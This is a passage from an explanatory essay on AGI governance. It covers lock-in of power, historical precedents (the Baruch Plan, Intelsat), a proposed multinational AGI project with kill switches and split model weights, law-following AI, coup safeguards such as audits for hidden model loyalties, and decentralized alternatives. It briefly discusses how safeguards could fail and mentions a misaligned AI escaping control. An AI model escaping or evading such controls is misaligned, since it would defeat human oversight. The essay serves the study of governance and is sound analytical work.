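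Finnveden and colleagues argue that such an institution is feasible, but they do not say that anyone is likely to build one. Their argument also assumes a solution to alignment, which nobody has yet. They are less sure that AI systems would keep their values than that computers could store those values.

The institution need not be permanent either. It would pursue its goals until something outside stopped it or until its own values "imply that they should stop". It could prevent revolutions and still let people change the system by voting. The same tools could therefore enforce a handover. A government could build its military AI to obey it until a fixed date, then to answer only to an elected assembly, and to refuse any order to change this. It would have to make that choice beforehand, while other parties could still withhold their cooperation and inspect the systems for secret loyalties,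 which would make the promise worthless.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes how a world government that could at first secure its position for only ten years might use that time to develop the means to secure another twenty, and those twenty to secure forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". On this account, an interim ruler could pass the point of no return well before the technology for permanent rule exists, and without ever deciding to rule permanently.

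An intelligence explosion would also create good reasons to concentrate power temporarily. New weapons might let small groups kill large numbers of people, and widespread surveillance could help stop them, but it would protect the people in power too. Later, they might not need surveillance to stay in power. MacAskill expects that most future minds will be AIs whose preferences somebody has chosen, and a regime could choose those preferences so that the AIs approve of it.

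MacAskill is not confident that any of this will happen, and he accepts that a dictator might later cede power. But preventing lock-in may require a strong authority. The economist Robin Hanson, responding to one of MacAskill's earlier books in Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, notes that MacAskill wants a central power able to stop change for a while and to limit competition between values. An authority with that much power could cause the lock-in that MacAskill wants it to prevent.

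### Would a secure ruler turn benevolent?

Some alignment writers are less troubled by permanent rule because they think a fully secure ruler would probably become kind. They argue that past rulers were cruel mainly because they feared being overthrown, wanted other people's wealth, and had advisers who lied to them. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have none of these problems. Making everyone rich would cost such a ruler almost nothing, so slight goodwill would be enough, and decades of honest advice might improve the ruler's values. 80,000 Hours agrees that a ruler who could never lose power would have no rational motive to torture dissidents, but does not find the overall case compelling.

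The optimists are right that no ruler in history has been this secure, so history offers only indirect evidence. But security would remove pressures to behave well as well as pressures to behave badly. MacAskill argues that people likely to become dictators are more likely than others to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic, and that a dictator never has to defend a moral view against an opponent. An honest AI adviser helps only if the ruler wants to hear criticism. The optimists also give no reason to expect a handover. Soares expected a careful group to give up its power, whereas the optimists' ruler keeps it and uses it well, which leaves everyone else's prosperity dependent on the ruler's continuing goodwill.

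Even a well-meaning ruler may hold the wrong values. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* uses simple models to estimate how many people should share power to give the future the best chance of going very well. The estimate is roughly 10,000 to 1 million, assuming that these people differ from each other as much as randomly chosen people do.

People who are strongly committed to the right values may be rare. If only one person in 10,000 is, a lone ruler almost certainly isn't, but a million powerholders would include about a hundred who are. Those hundred could trade with the rest for distant resources in space that most people care little about.

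Larger groups can also support things that each member values only slightly. Suppose each powerholder values a shared good one thousandth as much as a favourite private project. Nobody would put resources into the shared good alone, but if at least a thousand powerholders agree to contribute, they all benefit.

Diversity should improve moral reflection too, because equals can argue with each other, while a dictator's companions depend on the dictator and have every reason to agree. Most of this benefit comes from moving from one powerholder to between ten and a hundred. But a larger group is more likely to include someone willing to destroy everything, which is why one version of the model peaks at around 10,000 powerholders.

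These figures depend heavily on guesses. The article's best guess is that the ideal number is higher, because the models leave out fairness and the bad character of people who seize power. Diversity would matter less if everyone eventually reached the same correct values. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse are not convinced by two arguments for expecting such convergence, one based on people's present agreement on goods such as health and the other on past moral progress.

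The models are more useful for comparing possible interim rulers than for choosing how many there should be. Rule by fifty people from rival institutions would be far from pluralism, but they would probably reflect much better than one president or fifty executives of the same company.

### A worked example

A simple formula shows how these judgments combine. Catastrophe has a value of 0, a pluralist future has a value of 1, and permanent rule has a value of v. Let c be the chance of catastrophe, and s the chance of permanent rule if the world avoids catastrophe. The expected value of the future is then:

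Value = (1 − c)(1 − s(1 − v))

Suppose, for illustration, that concentrating power cuts the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 10% but raises the chance of permanent rule, if catastrophe is avoided, from 5% to 25%. On a scale where catastrophe is worth 0 and pluralism is worth 1, concentration has the lower expected value if permanent rule is worth 0.2 (0.72 against 0.768) and a slightly higher one if it is worth 0.5 (0.7875 against 0.78). The two options are equal when permanent rule is worth about 0.46. People who agree on every probability can therefore still disagree about the policy because they disagree about how bad a permanent ruler would be.

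The initial danger matters at least as much. In the table, the chances of permanent rule stay at 5% and 25% while the other numbers change.

| Chance of catastrophe, power spread → concentrated | Value of permanent rule (v) | Result with power spread | Result with power concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% → 10% | 0.2 | 0.768 | 0.72 |
| 20% → 10% | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.7875 |
| 90% → 80% | 0.2 | 0.096 | 0.16 |
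| 10% → 5% | 0.5 | 0.8775 | 0.83125 |

Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky can favour concentrating power even if they place no value on a future under permanent rule, because concentration doubles the chance of survival. Someone who starts from a 10% risk, closer to Hadshar and Davidson's view, has much less to gain from it. This probably explains much of the disagreement between people who want a pivotal act and people who fear coups.

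Among other simplifications, the formula treats every pluralist future as equally good and assumes that concentration reduces the chance of catastrophe. A single Western project might instead raise that chance by provoking China. Permanent rule could also be worse than extinction, in which case v is negative and concentration looks much worse.

But s depends on how the holder's power is set up. In the first row, concentration would be the better option if safeguards lowered the chance of permanent rule from 25% to below about 18%.

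## Arrangements meant to return or divide power

The United States has twice had a commanding lead in a new technology and offered to share control of it later. Most countries that voted on its 1946 atomic energy offer supported it, but the Soviet Union refused. Its 1964 offer on communications satellites succeeded, but the other countries that joined got their larger share of control about three years late.

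### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage all atomic activities that could endanger world security, and would license and inspect the rest. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch promised that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had once the controls were working. The United States would give up national control in stages, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation.

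The Soviet Union wanted to ban atomic weapons before working out controls, and it refused to give up its veto. The United States was rapidly demobilizing its army and feared Soviet troops in Europe, so it would not give up the bomb without controls, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. In December 1946 ten countries voted for the American plan for international control, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which effectively killed it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

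Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure of the Baruch Plan "overdetermined". The two powers distrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world, and by mid-1946 both were negotiating largely for propaganda. The order of the plan's stages was also a problem. The first stage was a survey of Soviet resources, which would have exposed Soviet secrets before the United States gave up much. The United States could then have withdrawn having given up little, so Zaidi and Dafoe describe the plan as containing a hidden American veto. According to Carnegie Endowment (2005), Stalin would not accept terms that might lock in the American advantage even briefly.

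Anyone who promises to share AGI once the danger has passed is asking for the same trust. The Acheson-Lilienthal report, an earlier American draft, partly addressed this problem by proposing to spread atomic plants across several countries, so that no single country would be left with all of them if the arrangement collapsed.

### Intelsat

Intelsat was the international consortium that built the first global satellite communications network. Its interim agreement of August 1964 gave the United States 61% of the votes (*Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*, UK Treaty Series, 1966). The agreement capped newcomers' votes, so the American share could never fall below about half. But for important decisions, such as budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, the United States also needed other members' votes worth 12.5 percentage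 points. If the members were still deadlocked after sixty days, 8.5 points were enough for some of these decisions.

The agreement required the United States to call a conference in early 1969 on permanent terms, which were meant to take effect by January 1, 1970. The conference opened in February 1969, but the new terms, which capped the American vote at 40%, did not take effect until February 1973. COMSAT, the American company that managed the system, also lost that role after a transition that ended in 1979.

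The interim agreement stayed in force until its replacement was ready, so the United States could have kept its majority for longer by refusing to settle. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) suggests why the United States accepted the bargain. Everyone expected the American technological lead to shrink, which would strengthen the Europeans' position later. The United States mainly wanted control over the early decisions, and it promised to renegotiate in exchange. It also needed other countries to reserve radio frequencies and allow ground stations on their territory. And it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, which would have been hard to win by imposing a system on its allies.

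America's allies have more leverage before AGI than they had in 1964, because the Dutch company ASML makes essential chip-making machines and Taiwan's TSMC makes the chips. But Forethought notes that the United States could stop depending on them once it has enough chips to develop AGI, or a chip industry of its own. If AGI then widened the American lead, the United States would have less reason to give up votes. Delay helped the other members of Intelsat, but after AGI it would probably help whoever held power, so the others would need to secure their terms beforehand.

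### An interim treaty for AGI

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), by MacAskill and Hadshar, explains why those terms could be so important. The board of the first AGI project would probably decide what its AI systems obey. After a large enough intelligence explosion, those systems might be able to disarm every other military power. The project would then be a de facto world government, and it could choose whether to give power back.

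MacAskill and Hadshar think this possibility strengthens the case for a project run by several democracies under explicitly temporary rules. They argue that the rules should be temporary because people will be better at designing a world government after more thought and with help from advanced AI. They also think each country's voting power should be fixed, because a country that could mass-produce digital citizens might otherwise outvote everyone else.

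MacAskill describes one such arrangement in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He wants the project to have at least a short-term monopoly on developing AGI, so that it can slow down at dangerous moments. He thinks even being able to pause for a few months could be hugely valuable. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could join, and those that stayed out but stopped training frontier models would get a share of the profits. MacAskill is only tentatively in favour of the idea and is sure that many of the details are wrong.

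The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, and later members and companies could buy the remaining 23%. Countries would have votes in proportion to their equity, but companies would have no votes.

The United States could therefore make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI and when to deploy a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founders. If every share counts towards the total, the United States would need almost 15 more percentage points to reach two thirds, which is nearly all the votes the other founders hold. It could make up any shortfall with votes from other countries. Any four of the other founders could block a major decision by refusing consent, and the United States could block one alone because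 everyone else combined has at most 48% of the votes.

The draft treaty in the appendix is weaker. It keeps the two-thirds vote but omits the rule about six founders, and it leaves unclear whether non-voting shares count towards the total. If they don't, and companies buy the whole 23%, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 shares, or 67.5%. It could then make every major decision alone, including amending the treaty. This would be easy to fix, but as drafted, share sales might remove the allies' main protection.

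The draft also gives the allies less say over spending than Intelsat did, because the budget isn't on the draft's list of major decisions. Deploying a model is on the list, but the draft doesn't define deployment. If deployment means release to outsiders, the United States could decide by an ordinary vote to use the strongest model inside the project.

### Kill switches and split weights

A majority shareholder could also ignore the votes and seize the project, so MacAskill proposes two physical safeguards. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could decrypt them unless six of them agreed. Cryptographers already know how to split a key so that any six of nine holders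 can rebuild it, but five or fewer learn nothing about it.

The encryption is most useful while the weights are in storage. To run a model, the project has to decrypt the weights somewhere, and people who control the machines may be able to copy them. Special hardware could make copying harder. But half of the machines would be in the United States, and the companies doing the work would probably be American. Once the US government had a complete copy and enough chips of its own, the other founders could no longer stop it from running the model by withholding their pieces of the key.

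A kill switch works only if an ally notices the seizure in time and the United States has not already disabled the switch. Using it would also deprive the allies of the AI, and the threat would become less believable as their economies came to depend on the AI. MacAskill suspects that the United States might not accept such switches. Lukas Finnveden suggested a milder version in which each founder could destroy only its own chips, but the United States would then keep its share.

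Both safeguards are most useful early, before the United States could run a stolen copy without the others. They could deter a seizure in the first months of the project, but they would do much less to make the United States hand over power years later. The draft treaty includes neither.

### What happens when the deadline passes

Under the draft treaty, members must make permanent arrangements within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. But the treaty does not specify what happens if they fail, and missing the deadline would not cut the American share, dissolve the project or give the other members their own copies of the model. If the interim rules continued, as Intelsat's did, the United States could keep its majority just by refusing every new proposal.

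The draft also leaves room for dispute about when the five years begin. An expert committee would decide, if necessary, whether AGI had arrived, but the draft doesn't specify who appoints it. A committee friendly to the holder of power could delay the deadline, possibly until 2045. Even five years may be too long, because MacAskill's own argument about lock-in escape velocity implies that a holder could use a few years of dominance to secure many more.

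The treaty would be stronger if the United States lost something when the deadline was missed. For example, its voting share could fall automatically to 40%, or each founder could receive a full copy of the weights. The United States would then have a reason to negotiate. It could still refuse to comply, but only by openly breaking the treaty, which the other founders could organize against much more easily than a negotiation that never ends.

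### AI that refuses unlawful orders

A soldier can refuse an illegal order. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey human laws, which would preserve some of that protection after machines replace soldiers and officials. These agents would refuse illegal orders, including their owners', and would not break the law to carry out legal ones. They would have legal duties without the full rights of legal persons, which *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) identifies as the proposal's central innovation.

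The case for requiring AI to follow the law is strongest for AI that governments use. Officials often have legal immunity, and a president may be able to pardon people who commit crimes on the government's behalf. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* that a human official may still fear prison or disgrace, but an AI system that only carries out its user's intentions has no such fear by default. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) therefore want governments to verify that AI agents will obey the law, even when told to break it, before entrusting them with power.

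A law-following AI army is vulnerable to a ruler who can change the law. If a compliant legislature cancelled elections by valid means, the army would enforce the cancellation. The ruler might not need a new statute. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss AI systems that judge legality by predicting what courts would decide, so a ruler who filled the courts with supporters could change the AI's behaviour without altering the AI. Designers could tie the systems to a constitution that is hard to amend, but somebody would still have to interpret it.

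A ruler could also retrain the system. Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups acknowledges that any fine-tuning could produce a model that violates its original rules. It suggests requiring several people to approve access, and storing a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places so that others can detect changes. The fingerprints would not reveal a second model that the ruler trains in secret.

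Law-following AI would still help, because a ruler would have to change the law or retrain the AI before giving the order. Changing the law is usually public and takes time, which gives opponents a chance to act while they still have some power.

### Safeguards against a coup

The coup report's other proposals would put more people in a position to notice a seizure of power and stop it. Independent auditors would look for secret loyalties in a model by examining the model, its training data, the code used to train it and the history of changes to that code. Different human teams would control different stages of development, even after AI could do all the work.

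Forethought proposes basing access on how dangerous each capability is. The public could use most capabilities. Developers would give strong hacking capabilities first to the people who protect critical systems. Employees and auditors would have access to AI that does AI research, to help them find hidden loyalties. Where AI for political strategy is too risky to release publicly, representatives of all political parties and foreign governments would still have access to it.

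Armed forces would buy AI from several independent suppliers, and no one person would command enough of it to stage a coup. A monopoly makes it hard to use several suppliers because it leaves no rival developers to buy from, but MacAskill's design allows the project to hire more than one company. Hiring several and keeping their models separate would preserve some independent checks, though there would be more models to secure.

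The coup report acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections. It predicts that removal will be harder if the protections cost little productivity and people widely understand the reasons for them. Protections that another institution controls, such as a company's contract terms or a legislature's oversight, are better still, because the leader can't simply remove them.

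### Other designs for shared control

Other proposals for an international project differ mainly in whether anyone else may build advanced AI. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed MAGIC, the Multinational AGI Consortium, in 2023. It would run the world's only advanced AI laboratory, under a global ban on similar work elsewhere. This would end the race more completely than MacAskill's coalition, but nobody outside the consortium would have comparable AI to check its power.

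*A Narrow Path* (2024), by Miotti and others, proposes first prohibiting superintelligence for twenty years while governments build international institutions to enforce the limits, including a joint research laboratory. This order is better for handing over power, because the institutions would exist before anyone had superintelligence. But the plan depends on governments maintaining a difficult ban for two decades.

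Several proposals are called "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory, where each member state has one vote. Most would pool public money and computers for research without banning other projects. Such a laboratory would concentrate little power, but it could not stop a reckless competitor.

Bostrom's open global investment model (2025) would leave AGI with one or more companies, in which people and governments around the world could buy shares. The host government would regulate the companies, and stronger corporate rules and international agreements would protect foreign investors. Bostrom considers the model very imperfect but practical, particularly if AGI comes soon. The model would spread profits more reliably than it would spread control. Foreign shareholders have rights only as long as the host country's courts enforce them, and a government with AGI might no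 longer need foreign capital.

### Doing without a central holder

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, opposes entrusting AGI to one group. In 2023 he proposed "d/acc", or speeding up defensive and decentralized technology such as secure software, better air filtering and faster vaccine development. If people can protect themselves, they have less need for a powerful guardian. In nine informal polls he ran on Twitter, most respondents preferred a ten-year delay in advanced AI to a monopoly by any single group. His followers are not a representative sample, but the result suggests that some people who fear AI are more afraid of one group monopolizing it.

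Buterin does allow for a way to pause AI in an emergency. In 2025 he suggested that large AI chips should stop working unless three international bodies renewed their permission every week. The permission would cover all such chips or none, so the three bodies could pause AI everywhere but could not favour one country's chips. They would have much less power than a monopoly project because they would have no AGI of their own.

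Advocates of open model weights want developers to publish their models so that anyone with enough computers can run them. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard argued in 2023 that restricting the strongest models to a few approved organizations would concentrate power in those organizations, and that society defends itself better when many people have access. Forethought mentions publishing the weights as one way for the first AGI project to give power back. But equal access to a model would not make people equally powerful, because a company or government with a thousand times more computing power could run a thousand times as many copies.

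The main reply to both camps is that dangerous capabilities would spread along with useful ones. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall them, and users can train away the safeguards. If a model could help a small group make a biological weapon, millions of well-intentioned users might not be able to undo the harm. Buterin's answer is to build the defences first, which is sensible if there is time, but AI may be able to design new pathogens long before most buildings have better air filters.

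This is a good argument against publishing everything, but it doesn't justify giving one party sole access. Forethought thinks that even military capabilities need oversight from several government bodies. Several governments, companies and auditors could have access to a dangerous model without it being released to the public. That would create more opportunities for theft than a single holder would, but far fewer than open release.

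The AI Now Institute, an American research organization critical of the technology industry, objects that the debate treats concentration of power as a future choice. In its view, a few companies already hold too much power through their control of computing infrastructure, data and access to customers, and talk of AGI and a race with China helps them win public support. Its co-director Sarah Myers West has argued, with David Gray Widder and Meredith Whittaker, that open models alone will not change this because developers still depend on the big companies' infrastructure.

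AI Now favours antitrust enforcement, stronger regulation and organized pressure from workers and the public. These measures would not stop a misaligned AI from escaping, and breaking up companies could intensify the AI race. But they rely on courts, legislatures and workers that still have power over the companies, whereas an interim holder of power would have to keep its promise to return it only after AGI had weakened all three.
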